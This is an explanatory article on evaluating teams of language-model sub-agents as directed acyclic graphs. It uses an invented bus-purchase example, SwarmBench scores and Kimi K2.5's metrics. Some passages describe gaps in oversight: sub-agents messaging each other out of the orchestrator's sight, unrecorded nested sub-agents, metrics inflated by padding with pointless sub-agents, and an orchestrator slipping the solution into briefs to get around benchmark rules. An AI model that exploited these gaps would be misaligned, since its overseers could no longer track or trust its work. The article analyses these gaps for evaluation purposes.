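# Teams of Language-Model Sub-Agents as Directed Acyclic Graphs: Evaluation and Control

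## From one agent's trajectory to a graph of delegated work

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads some text, chooses an action, and reads the result. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a search, open a file, or execute a program. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or when someone stops it.

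Many agents can now start other agents, give each one part of a task and combine the results, so a single user request may set a whole team of models to work. The record of such a run branches and rejoins instead of forming a single sequence of steps. Finding out what the run cost or where it went wrong therefore means working with a graph, usually a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to a point already visited.

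A single agent's context is the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. Its trajectory is the ordered record of what it observed and did. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, write a trajectory of T steps as τ = (x₁, …, x_T), where each step x_t = (o_t, a_t) pairs a new observation with the action the agent took next. A context has a maximum size, and when a long run fills it, the software may replace old text with a summary. The replaced steps remain in the trajectory, though the model can no longer read them.

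A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task in a separate context. The agent that splits the task, starts the sub-agents and combines their reports is the orchestrator. For the orchestrator, starting a sub-agent is a tool call like any other. It sends a brief (the instructions and material for the job) and receives a report. The sub-agent runs its own loop to produce that report, perhaps for hundreds of steps.

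Claude Code, a coding agent, works this way. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the orchestrator passes a sub-agent only the text of the call to its delegation tool, Agent, and receives only the sub-agent's final message. A sub-agent can therefore read dozens of files without adding their contents to the orchestrator's context. This keeps that context short and clean, but it also limits the orchestrator's information about the sub-agent's work to what the final message contains.

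### Where delegated subquestions come from

The idea of delegated work predates the software. In the second half of the 2010s, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for one person to judge. A person would split a question into subquestions, let copies of the system answer them, and compose a final answer for the system to learn from. In the limiting case, which he named HCH, a person consults a machine that imitates that person consulting the machine, and so on without end. The research organisation Ought studied such splitting of questions under the name factored cognition. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, largely a review of Christiano's work, starts from a worker who has 15 minutes for a short task and compares two ways of using n such workers. With iteration, each worker leaves notes for the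 next. With recursion, each worker can put subquestions to further workers, up to a limit of n calls. To find 351 × 5019 by recursion, the top worker asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, then asks for the sum of those two results and another 5019, and replies 1,761,669 without doing any of the arithmetic.

### How agents delegate now

Commercial agents adopted the recursive structure for more everyday reasons. It keeps bulky output out of the main context and lets independent parts of a task run at the same time. In Claude Code, the model decides when to delegate unless the user asks for a particular sub-agent. The model writes the brief, and the sub-agent starts with a fresh context. According to Anthropic, most sub-agents also load the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's state. A fork, by contrast, copies the whole conversation so far and then continues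 separately. Sub-agents usually run in the background, so the tool call returns at once and the report arrives some turns later.

OpenAI has been more cautious with Codex, its coding agent. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. A typical request is to review a proposed code change with one agent each for security, code quality, bugs and a few other points. Codex waits for all of them to finish and returns one combined answer. By default, its sub-agents cannot start further sub-agents, and at most six agent threads can be open at once. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and 20 sub-agents running at once. OpenClaw, an agent framework, has a default depth of five, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Users can change these settings, and vendors often revise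 them.

Research tasks follow the same pattern. In a web-search task from Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, sub-agents look up facts online and the main agent assembles them into one table. Gao and colleagues also give the act of delegation a compact formal shape. At each step the orchestrator observes the current state and picks an action, and one of the available actions is to spawn an agent. That action creates sub-agent i with a configuration φᵢ = (rᵢ, mᵢ, τᵢ, cᵢ): a role, an underlying model, a set of tools, and a local context or brief. (The τᵢ here stands for tools and has nothing to do with the τ of a trajectory.)

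The most important part of this definition is when the team is chosen. In older multi-agent systems, a programmer set the roles in advance, such as a planner, a coder and a tester. Here the orchestrator creates sub-agents during the run, and may respond to one report by starting two more, so nobody can draw the full graph until the run is over. Anthropic warns developers that one prompt "can grow into a tree of agents" and that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which is a reason to limit the depth of delegation, the number of sub-agents and spending.

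### The running example: should a city buy electric buses?

Suppose a city asks an agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The orchestrator plans the work, starts four sub-agents and writes the answer. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Piece of work | Agent | Minutes | Uses the output of |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Plan | Orchestrator | 1 | – |
| Purchase prices | A | 6 | Plan |
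| Route lengths | B | 4 | Plan |
| Depot charging | C | 5 | Plan, B |
| Total cost | D | 3 | Plan, A, B, C |
| Answer | Orchestrator | 1 | D |

C needs to know from B how far the buses drive in a day before it can work out how many chargers the depot needs. D needs the prices from A, the charging equipment from C, and the route lengths from B to estimate a year's electricity. The orchestrator can start A and B together, but it has to hold back C until B has reported, and D until the other three have.

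### Chains, trees and directed acyclic graphs

A directed graph consists of nodes and the arrows, or edges, between them. The simplest connected shape is a chain, a single line of nodes in which each edge leads to the next node. Ought's iteration is a chain, and so is a single agent's trajectory if we draw edges only from each step to the next.

A tree has one root, and exactly one path connects each node to it. The edges may all point away from the root, as in a family tree, or all point towards it, as when departments report to a head office. Ought's recursion is a tree in both directions, since subquestions go out from the root and answers come back.

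In a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, a node may have any number of incoming and outgoing edges, and more than one route may connect the same pair of nodes. The only rule is that following the edges in their direction never leads back to the starting node. Every chain is a tree, and every tree whose edges point consistently one way is a DAG.

Take the reports that the bus sub-agents use from one another. The edges are B→C, A→D, B→D and C→D. There are two routes from B to D, one direct and one through C, so this is a DAG and not a tree. If D had no need of the route lengths, the edge B→D would disappear and the rest would be a tree with D at its root. One agent's output with two users is enough to make the difference. (The plan feeds all four sub-agents and adds further edges, but the point holds without them.)

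This matters in practice because a mistake in a tree of reports has only one path to the root. Here, if B measures a bus line wrongly, the mistake reaches D through both the electricity estimate and the number of chargers. D may then treat the agreement between the two figures as confirmation.

### Three graphs of the same run

"The graph of the run" could refer to which agent started which, whose output went into whose work, or how the agents could affect one another. A graph of one of these can be badly misleading about the others.

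The spawn tree records which agent started which. In the bus run it has four edges, from the orchestrator to each of A, B, C and D, so it looks like a star. It is always a tree because each sub-agent is started by exactly one agent. It is also the easiest of the graphs to recover, because software can log it automatically. In Claude Code, for example, every message from inside a sub-agent carries the identifier of the tool call that launched it. A spawn edge normally carries authority as well as work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation assigns responsibility and authority for the result as well as dividing up the task. The spawn tree is therefore the natural place to find out on whose behalf an agent acted. The only relationship it records between B and C is that the orchestrator started both.

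The dependency graph records whose output was used in whose work. The last column of the table above lists its edges. Yuan and colleagues offer a precise test for such an edge, which they state for the steps of a single trajectory. Let H_t be the history before step t, and let Q_t be the expected return, roughly how well the task will turn out, if the agent takes action a_t. Step t depends directly on an earlier step i if deleting step i from the history lowers that value by more than a threshold δ:

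Q_t(a_t | o_t, H_t without x_i) < Q_t(a_t | o_t, H_t) − δ

Applied to a team, the test would make D depend on B if some step of D would have been clearly worse without B's findings, whichever way those findings reached D. (Yuan and colleagues want the graph chiefly for its bridge edges, single dependencies that alone hold two parts of it together.)

An evaluator cannot read Q_t directly from a log. The log shows that B's report was in D's context, but whether D used it is a counterfactual question, so the evaluator has to estimate the answer or rerun the step without the report. The test also fails when the same information arrives twice. Suppose C's report repeats the route lengths from B's report. If either report is removed, D still has the lengths from the other, so under the formula D depends on neither report for them, even though it could not have finished without the lengths. Yuan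 and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every step contributes to some later decision, and they argue that steps that do not can be discarded. This is safe for one redundant step at a time but not for two that supply the same information, and teams of agents produce a great deal of overlapping text.

The communication graph records every channel through which agents actually affect one another, including shared files and machines. In the plain version of the bus run, it is a star like the spawn tree, but each channel runs both ways, with the orchestrator sending briefs and the sub-agents returning reports. B and C have no direct channel. The dependency B→C exists because the orchestrator copies the route lengths from B's report into C's brief. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) identifies this relay as the weak point of the orchestrator design, because the orchestrator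 has to notice that one sub-agent's finding matters to another, and details often drop out after several such handoffs.

The same article describes designs with other channels, including teams of long-lived workers that take tasks from a common queue, message buses on which agents publish events for subscribers, and shared stores that every agent reads and writes directly. Even ordinary Claude Code sub-agents can communicate outside the star if they have the messaging tool. A sub-agent with this tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session and can write to any of them. If B sends its route lengths straight to C, the spawn tree and the dependency graph stay the same, but the communication graph gains an edge, and the orchestrator may never see what B sent.

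The communication graph is the hardest of the three to draw in full. A developer can list the channels the software provides on purpose, but two agents may still affect each other through a temporary directory, or because one uses up a quota the other needs.

### Why steps cannot form a cycle and agents can

Calling these runs acyclic sounds wrong at first. The orchestrator briefs B, and B reports to the orchestrator, which already makes a circle.

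The cycle comes from drawing one node per agent, and it disappears when each step has its own node. A step reads its input at the start and produces its action at the end. If step s uses the output of step r, then r ended before s began, so r also ended before s ended. End times therefore increase along every path, and no path can return to the step where it started. Yuan and colleagues make this argument, noting that all edges point forward in time. It doesn't require the steps to come from a single agent or the agents to take turns, so the graph of steps is acyclic even when any number of sub-agents run at once.

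Merging an agent's steps into one node loses their order in time. The orchestrator plans before B works and answers afterward, so a single orchestrator node appears to come both before and after B. The table of the bus run avoids this by giving the plan and the answer separate rows. The same problem arises in the generator-verifier loop, which Anthropic describes as the simplest multi-agent pattern. One agent drafts, another checks the draft and sends it back with objections, and the two repeat this until the draft passes. With one node per agent, the graph is a two-node cycle. Giving each step its own node removes the cycle. The steps then run draft 1, verdict 1, draft 2, verdict 2, with another edge from draft 1 to draft 2 because the drafting agent remembers its first attempt. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for mutual delegation, in which two agents each hand work to the other, and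 separating the steps removes that cycle too.

Ought devised a good notation for this before there were products to apply it to. An agent that has not yet received a message is named @1. If a user asks it for the size of a football field, it returns a reply and a pointer to @2, which is the same agent after that exchange. Asking @2 about a soccer field produces @3. All three names stay valid, so the user can go back and ask @2 a different question. Ought treats an agent as a series of fixed versions, each with one state, and the arrows between them only run from earlier versions to later ones.

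A graph of agents' steps can be acyclic and still grow indefinitely. Anthropic warns of reactive loops in systems with a shared store, in which one agent writes a finding, a second responds, the first responds to that, and the two keep spending money without getting closer to a result. Each response is a new step, so the graph has no cycle and grows until a time limit or some other rule ends the exchange. A plan, unlike a record of completed steps, can contain a cycle. If the orchestrator had told C to wait for D's total and D to wait for C's chargers, neither could have started, and the log would show two idle agents rather than the cycle that blocked them.

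### Retries, resumptions, nested sub-agents and a shared file

Four common events show how far the three graphs can drift apart.

Suppose first that A stops after four minutes because the model provider's server fails, and the orchestrator starts a replacement, A′, with the same brief. The spawn tree now has five sub-agents. Whether A belongs in the dependency graph depends on whether the orchestrator uses its partial work. In Claude Code, the message about a failed background sub-agent includes its last output. If the orchestrator copies three useful prices from that output into the new brief, it creates an edge A→A′. Yuan and colleagues propose a method that does something similar on purpose, writing a trace of the failure into the parent's history before the parent tries again. If the orchestrator ignores the partial output, A has no outgoing edge, and anyone tracing the origin of the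 answer can leave it out. A's four minutes still count toward the total cost, because the city has paid for them. The communication graph may also still connect A and A′, for instance through a half-written file that A left in the directory where A′ now works.

Resuming a sub-agent looks similar from outside but has a different structure. Suppose C has reported, and the orchestrator then asks it whether the depot could manage with night charging alone. In Claude Code, each call of the Agent tool creates a new instance, but a message to a finished sub-agent starts a new run with the same identifier and full history. The spawn tree does not change, but the dependency graph needs two nodes, C₁ and C₂, like Ought's versions, with an edge from C₁ to C₂ for everything that C remembers. C has one identifier but two runs, so the number of agents depends on which is counted.

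A resumed sub-agent can also report to a different agent from the one that started it, because a sub-agent with the messaging tool may resume another that has finished. If D resumes A in an interactive session to ask about battery warranties, A's second report goes to D, although the orchestrator started A. The spawn edge between the orchestrator and A doesn't change. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an earlier edition of the same documentation, adds that a background sub-agent keeps the depth at which it first started, whichever agent resumes it, so that it cannot gain extra layers of delegation when an agent higher up resumes it.

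A sub-agent can also start its own sub-agent, as when C passes the question of electricity tariffs to a helper, E. The spawn tree gains a second level, orchestrator→C→E, and the dependency graph gains the edge E→C if C uses E's output. By default, C waits for E, and the orchestrator receives only C's report. The orchestrator may have no record of E, even when E supplied the tariff that determines the result of the whole calculation. Here too, some configurations allow a report to go to an agent other than the one that started the work. Developers who run Claude Code from their own programs can let nested sub-agents run in the background without the parent waiting for them. If E is still running when C finishes, E's report goes to the main conversation, and the orchestrator receives a result from an agent it did not brief.

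Finally, suppose A and C both keep their figures in one spreadsheet of assumptions. A enters the purchase price. C, which opened the sheet before that, adds its charger costs and saves its older copy over the new one, erasing the price. D then opens the sheet, finds no price, and may guess one. A and C are siblings in the spawn tree, with no edge between them, and the dependency graph has no such edge either because neither used the other's work. Only the communication graph can represent what happened, as an edge from C to A that runs through the file. Anthropic describes this hazard for agent teams, where two workers may edit the same file or make incompatible changes without knowing of each other's edits. Giving each agent its own copy of the files would close this channel, at least until somebody merges the copies.

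Ought wanted to rule out such effects, so it preferred data that no agent can change after it is created. Its reason had more to do with instructing agents than with losing files. If an agent affects the rest of the team only through its parent, one instruction is enough: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." When an agent can change things elsewhere in the tree without going through its parent, that instruction is no longer enough to guide it, since C followed it exactly and still wiped out A's work.

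## Measuring cost, time and success in a branching run

For a single agent, the number of steps is a rough guide to both time and cost, because the steps run one after another and the customer pays for each. In a team, the total number of steps is a poorer guide to time because sub-agents can work in parallel. Ten sub-agents that take 20 steps each can finish about as soon as one of them would alone, but the customer still pays for all 200 steps. The orchestrator's own log may contain only a dozen steps.

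Final accuracy is also harder to interpret. A team may answer more questions correctly than a single agent because it divided the work, or because it made more model calls, included a stronger model, or used tools that the single agent lacked. The final answer can also be right when part of the work was wrong. In the bus example, B could measure a line wrongly and the city would still get the right advice if electric buses are the better choice by a wide margin.

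### Work and critical path

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty when they began to run programs on many processors, and they settled on two quantities. Work is the sum of the times that all the pieces take. The critical path is the longest chain of pieces in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding processors cannot make the run shorter than this chain.

The bus run contains 1 + 6 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 20 minutes of work. Four routes lead from the plan to the answer:

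| Route | Minutes |
| :- | :- |
| Plan, B, C, D, answer | 1 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 14 |
| Plan, A, D, answer | 1 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 11 |
| Plan, C, D, answer | 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10 |
| Plan, B, D, answer | 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 9 |

The critical path is 14 minutes, so four sub-agents give a speed-up of at most 20/14, or 1.43. A and B start at minute 1. B reports at minute 5, and C then begins. A reports at minute 7, C at minute 10 and D at minute 13, and the answer is ready at minute 14. At most two sub-agents are busy at once, so a limit of two would not delay the answer.

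The critical path also shows which improvements would shorten the run. If A could find the purchase prices instantly, the total work would fall to 14 minutes, but the run would still take 14. Cutting C from five minutes to two would shorten the run to 11. Speeding up C further would not help, because the path through A also takes 11 minutes.

Failures affect work and elapsed time differently. In the earlier case where A fails after four minutes and A′ ignores its partial output, A′ runs from minute 5 to minute 11, D has to wait for it, and the answer arrives at minute 15. The failure adds four minutes of work and one minute of elapsed time. A critical path computed from the dependency graph alone would still be 14 minutes, because nothing in that graph links A to A′. To account for the full elapsed time, an evaluator has to include waits in which no information was passed, such as A′ waiting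 for A to fail.

The figure of 1.43 compares the team with its own pieces run one after another. A single agent writes no briefs and waits for no reports, so it might answer the whole bus question in 12 minutes, which is faster than the team. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that parallel sub-agents save time compared with doing the same work in sequence, but that teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. If a team does k times the work of a single agent, it finishes sooner only when its work divided by its critical path is greater than k. The bus team would therefore be slower than a single agent if it did 50 per cent more work.

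### Counting tokens

Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In its own testing, Anthropic found that teams typically use 3 to 10 times more tokens than single agents on equivalent tasks. It attributes the increase to context copied into several agents, messages between them, and summaries written for each handoff. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic does not name the tasks or models behind the 3-to-10 range, so the range is best treated as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

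Part of the overhead comes from handling every message twice, once when the sender writes it and once when the receiver reads it. The cost model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore counts a message of m tokens as about 2m. If B's route lengths take up 1,000 tokens, getting them to C and D uses 6,000, because B writes them, the orchestrator reads them and copies them into a brief for each agent, and C and D each read their copy. The same model gives a limit on team size. An agent with room for W tokens can read at most W/m reports of m tokens each, so an orchestrator with a context of 200,000 tokens could read 40 reports of 5,000 tokens, with no space left to do anything with them.

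A model processes its whole context again at every step, which further complicates the count and means that splitting a task can save tokens. Suppose each minute of the bus run is one step and adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent that did all 20 steps would read 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on up to 20,000 at the last, for a total of 210,000. The team's contexts are shorter, so its total is 55,000, before counting instructions, briefs and reports. Both produce the same 20,000 tokens of new text. Providers often charge less for recently processed text kept in a cache, so the bill will fall somewhere between counting every reading in full and counting each token once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed protocol for comparing teams with single agents, calls for logging cached and uncached input separately, partly for this reason. A claim that a team used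 "three times as many tokens" is hard to interpret unless it states how repeated text was counted.

### What a fair comparison has to match

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources for an evaluator to log: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools and checkers. Almost no comparison can equalise all six, so the evaluator declares before seeing the results which ones to match. The evaluator then compares each resource on its own scale and never adds them together.

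The team and the single agent don't need exactly equal amounts even of the declared resources, because the direction of the difference matters more. Suppose a team uses 60,000 tokens per question and gets 70 questions out of 100 right. If a single agent gets 60 right on 20,000 tokens, the result is undetermined, since more tokens might have raised its score to match the team's. If the single agent had 60,000 tokens or more and still got 60, the team has a real lead over that agent as far as tokens are concerned, though a better-designed single agent might do more with the same budget. If a single agent got 70 on 20,000 tokens, that would rule out any gain from the team, because a larger budget could only help the best single-agent method.

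A team's measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single pass of a model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline could combine several independent attempts, for example by majority vote. He chose the studies deliberately, and six of the nine were sceptical audits, so 53 out of 123 does not estimate the rate across the field.

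Elapsed time also needs a definition, because "latency" can mean the summed duration of all calls or the time from start to finish. In the bus run, the first is 20 minutes and the second is 14. Two systems can also rank differently by money than by tokens when a team gives routine work to a cheap model. Equal token allowances may not lead to equal use. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same allowance of thinking tokens. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 models showed much less thinking than requested in a single call, and more when the same allowance covered several calls. An evaluator should therefore record the tokens each system used as well as its allowance.

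The team and the single agent it is compared with should use the same models and tools wherever possible. If sub-agents may use a search engine, a single agent without one is a poor baseline. Published results should also report the limits on depth and number of agents, and how many agents actually ran, because a finding about six sub-agents in one layer may not hold for 20 in three layers.

### Critical steps in Kimi K2.5

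Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of language models, uses a version of the critical path to train and test its teams. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name, divides a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in a single step, either by using a tool itself or by starting a group of sub-agents that run in parallel. The stage counts for as many steps as the orchestrator took plus those of the busiest sub-agent:

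critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Here t numbers the stages and i numbers the sub-agents within a stage. Moonshot limits critical steps instead of total steps, so starting more sub-agents helps only if it shortens the longest branch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says the measure separates real parallel progress from padded traces, but notes that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm and that others can reproduce the work only in part.

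However, counting critical steps gives only limited protection against padding. If the longest sub-agent in a group takes 100 steps, adding 98 more sub-agents of 100 steps each leaves the critical steps unchanged but can multiply the group's work by up to 99. Critical steps measure time, so a team can score well on them with almost any amount of total work. Moonshot uses a separate training reward to discourage pointless sub-agents.

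The formula can also get time wrong, because it assumes that the orchestrator waits for a whole group to finish before going on. Suppose each step in the bus run takes a minute and the orchestrator spends one step starting each group. If the orchestrator starts A and B together, then C, then D, the formula gives (1 + 6) + (1 + 5) + (1 + 3) + 1 = 18 minutes. If it waits and starts A with C, the formula gives (1 + 4) + (1 + 6) + (1 + 3) + 1 = 17. But where sub-agents run in the background, as they usually do in Claude Code, C can start as soon as B reports, even if A is still running. The first schedule then takes 16 minutes and the second still takes 17, so the formula gives the slower schedule the lower total.

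Moonshot's main result on speed comes from WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many facts from the web into a table. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a team of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. As the target score rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value. The launch post on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, gives the same 3 to 4.5 range as a saving in critical steps, so it is unclear how much of this result Moonshot timed with a clock. Either way, the team could still have cost more to run than the single agent.

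The team's advantage in accuracy depends heavily on the single agent it is compared with. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, the team scored 78.4 per cent, while the same model working alone, with no way to manage a full context, scored 60.6. With software that discarded old material when the context filled up, the single agent scored 74.9, which cut the team's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. According to Kimi, the BrowseComp team was limited to 15 steps for the orchestrator and 100 for each sub-agent, and Moonshot advertises up to 100 sub-agents. Such limits restrict how long a run can last but still allow a great deal of total work.

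### SwarmBench

Most agent benchmarks were designed for single agents. Gao and colleagues built SwarmBench to test the orchestrator. Its eight tasks fall into three groups and have 50 samples each, 400 in all.

Three tasks mainly test how the orchestrator splits up work: olympiad-level mathematics, questions about collections of more than 24 documents, and a download task where an average of 11 files per sample are hidden among drafts, duplicates and outdated versions. Another three mainly test delegation. In one, the orchestrator creates reviewers with different perspectives on a scientific paper, and in another it has sub-agents search logs and measurements for the cause of a software failure. The third is a treasure hunt on a nine-by-nine map. The orchestrator sits at a base and directs scouts, who find keys and open chests, and carriers, who bring the chests back to the base, where they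 count as delivered; chests left on the map don't count. The last two tasks, writing a long survey article and filling a table from web searches, depend most on combining results.

The orchestrator may not use tools or answer the task itself, and the software hides part of the task material from it. It can only create sub-agents, choose a model for each, brief them, wait, and combine what they return. All orchestrators choose from the same pool of six smaller models. The table gives scores out of 100 for the ten orchestrators, then for the six pool models working alone.

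| Model | Maths | Download | Documents | Review | Root cause | Treasure | Long text | Wide search | Mean |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| **As orchestrator** | | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 48.8 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 81.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397b | 64.0 | 67.1 | 29.5 | 75.5 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
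| DeepSeek v3.2 | 56.0 | 79.5 | 32.1 | 76.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 39.0 | 78.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 29.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.5 | 55.9 | 31.3 | 78.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 30.7 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 65.4 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 78.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40.5 | 19.1 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.1 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 76.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 40.7 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
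| Qwen3-30b | 69.0 | 21.7 | 21.6 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 11.3 | 25.2 |
| **Working alone** | | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.0 | 45.7 | 18.2 | 68.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 33.4 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 65.4 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 7.0 | 23.8 |
| GLM-4.5-air | 24.1 | 33.5 | 17.0 | 60.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 7.9 | 21.3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 14.0 | 41.3 | 20.1 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 8.1 | 20.3 |
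| Qwen3.5-35b | 21.6 | 36.0 | 15.3 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 5.1 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.3 | 36.6 | 13.6 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 7.0 | 17.9 |

GPT-5.4 leads on six of the eight tasks. Since every orchestrator had the same pool of helpers, the spread in the upper part of the table is good evidence that orchestrators differ. On the download task, scores range from 21.7 to 87.8. A badly orchestrated team can also do worse than a single model. On the same task, each of the six pool models scored higher working alone than the team did under Qwen3-30b.

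Small differences are less reliable. Gao and colleagues ran some settings five times and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.6 points. Those reruns used the same 50 samples, so they don't capture the variation that comes from which samples were chosen for the benchmark. For a pass-or-fail task such as the mathematics, that variation alone gives a score of 60% on 50 problems a standard error of about seven points. The mean column also averages scores on quite different scales, since a mediocre paper review earns more than 50 points and no system scores above 11 on the treasure hunt.

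Spending more improved results mainly on mathematics and downloading. On most other tasks, some cheap settings did nearly as well as the most expensive one. Qwen3-30b often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397b and scored lower, which Gao and colleagues attribute to extra exchanges and repeated work under a weak orchestrator. They calculate cost with one input price per model, so their figures don't separate cached text from new text.

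### Parallelism rate and parallelism gain

SwarmBench measures parallel work in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once while at least one is running. In the bus run, the four sub-agents work for a combined 18 minutes over a 12-minute stretch, so the rate is 1.5. The parallelism gain is the summed time of all model and tool calls divided by the elapsed time. For the bus run, that is 20/14, the same 1.43 as before.

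A high rate did not guarantee a high gain. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain but only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the time saved depends on a sensible structure, with little waiting and no repeated work.

That conclusion is plausible, but the parallelism gain doesn't test it reliably, because the numerator counts all the team's work, useful or not. Adding two pointless sub-agents to the bus run, each working for five minutes alongside A, would raise the gain from 1.43 to 30/14, or 2.14, but the answer would still arrive at minute 14. Only a comparison with the time a competent single agent takes would expose this wasted effort.

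### What the restricted orchestrator isolates

The orchestrator cannot work on the task itself, which keeps a strong model from ignoring its helpers and solving everything alone. But a model that knows how to solve a problem can still put most of the solution into the brief. This may be why Qwen3-30b ranks third among the orchestrators on mathematics, the task in which the orchestrator sees most of the material, despite ranking last on average.

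An orchestrator's score also partly reflects how well it knows the six models in its pool. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes from its earlier runs on the benchmark, covering good workflows, small tricks, and the strengths of each pool model. Scores rose by 0.3 to 6.5 points on the four tasks they tried. Removing the notes on the pool models lowered scores the most.

The table doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 should delegate at all, because it includes no run in which GPT-5.4 works alone. The single agents are the smaller pool models, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears as both a single agent and an orchestrator. In ordinary use, an orchestrator can open a file to check a suspicious report, or do a short task itself when briefing a sub-agent would take longer. SwarmBench allows neither, although knowing when not to delegate is a large part of an orchestrator's job.

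Gao and colleagues ran one comparison at equal cost. They let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 reason, reflect and revise until it had spent as much as the average team under the same model. On long texts, the extra spending raised its score from 26.2 to 31.3, still below the team's 40.5. The team also stayed ahead on the document and web-search tasks, but not on finding root causes. This is good evidence that extra spending alone does not explain the team's lead. However, the team could use five other models and the single agent could not, so the comparison does not control for the choice of models.

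An orchestrator's score can depend heavily on the test setup. Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0 on WideSearch with Moonshot's own agent-team software, but 12.1 on SwarmBench's web-search task, which draws on the same dataset and uses the same type of score. The two tests differ in their samples, sub-agent models, tools and rules, so neither score measures the orchestrator alone.

### Model judges of the process

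To find out where orchestrators go wrong, Gao and colleagues had a language model read each orchestrator's trace and score its decomposition, delegation and aggregation from 0 to 100. Aggregation, the combining of sub-agents' results, scored lowest overall. Tasks involving long texts and web search lost the most marks in aggregation, while mathematics was the hardest to decompose.

The judge's scores reflect a particular view of good orchestration. Its instructions are to ignore whether the final answer is correct and to penalise missing delegation, so an orchestrator that rightly did not delegate would score poorly. The benchmark's rules may also partly explain the low aggregation scores, because an orchestrator without tools cannot look up a disputed fact. It has to start another sub-agent or choose between the reports it already has.

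To check the judge, a human annotator marked 50 traces from each of the eight tasks. The correlation between the human's and the model's marks was 0.79 for decomposition, 0.77 for delegation and 0.73 for aggregation, and the rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.74. For the quality of the finished paper reviews and long texts, with 100 outputs of each, the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.80. This agreement is good enough for telling good traces from bad ones across a large set. It is too weak for relying on the judge's mark for a single run, because a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half the variation in one set of marks unexplained by the other. With only one annotator, the data also can't show how closely two people would have agreed.

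Correlation is also the wrong check for the main finding, that aggregation is the weakest skill. If the judge took 15 points off every aggregation mark, its correlation with the annotator would stay the same, and aggregation would look like the weakest skill whether or not it was. Comparing the annotator's average marks for the three skills would test the finding directly.

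## Which tasks gain from being split among sub-agents

The orchestrator has to delegate in SwarmBench, but in ordinary use it can also do the work itself, so it first has to decide whether to start any sub-agents. Companies that build agents have disagreed about this since at least June 2025, when Anthropic described a research system built as a team of agents and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build such teams. Both companies have since qualified their positions, and researchers have measured which tasks gain from being split and which lose.

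### The case for delegation

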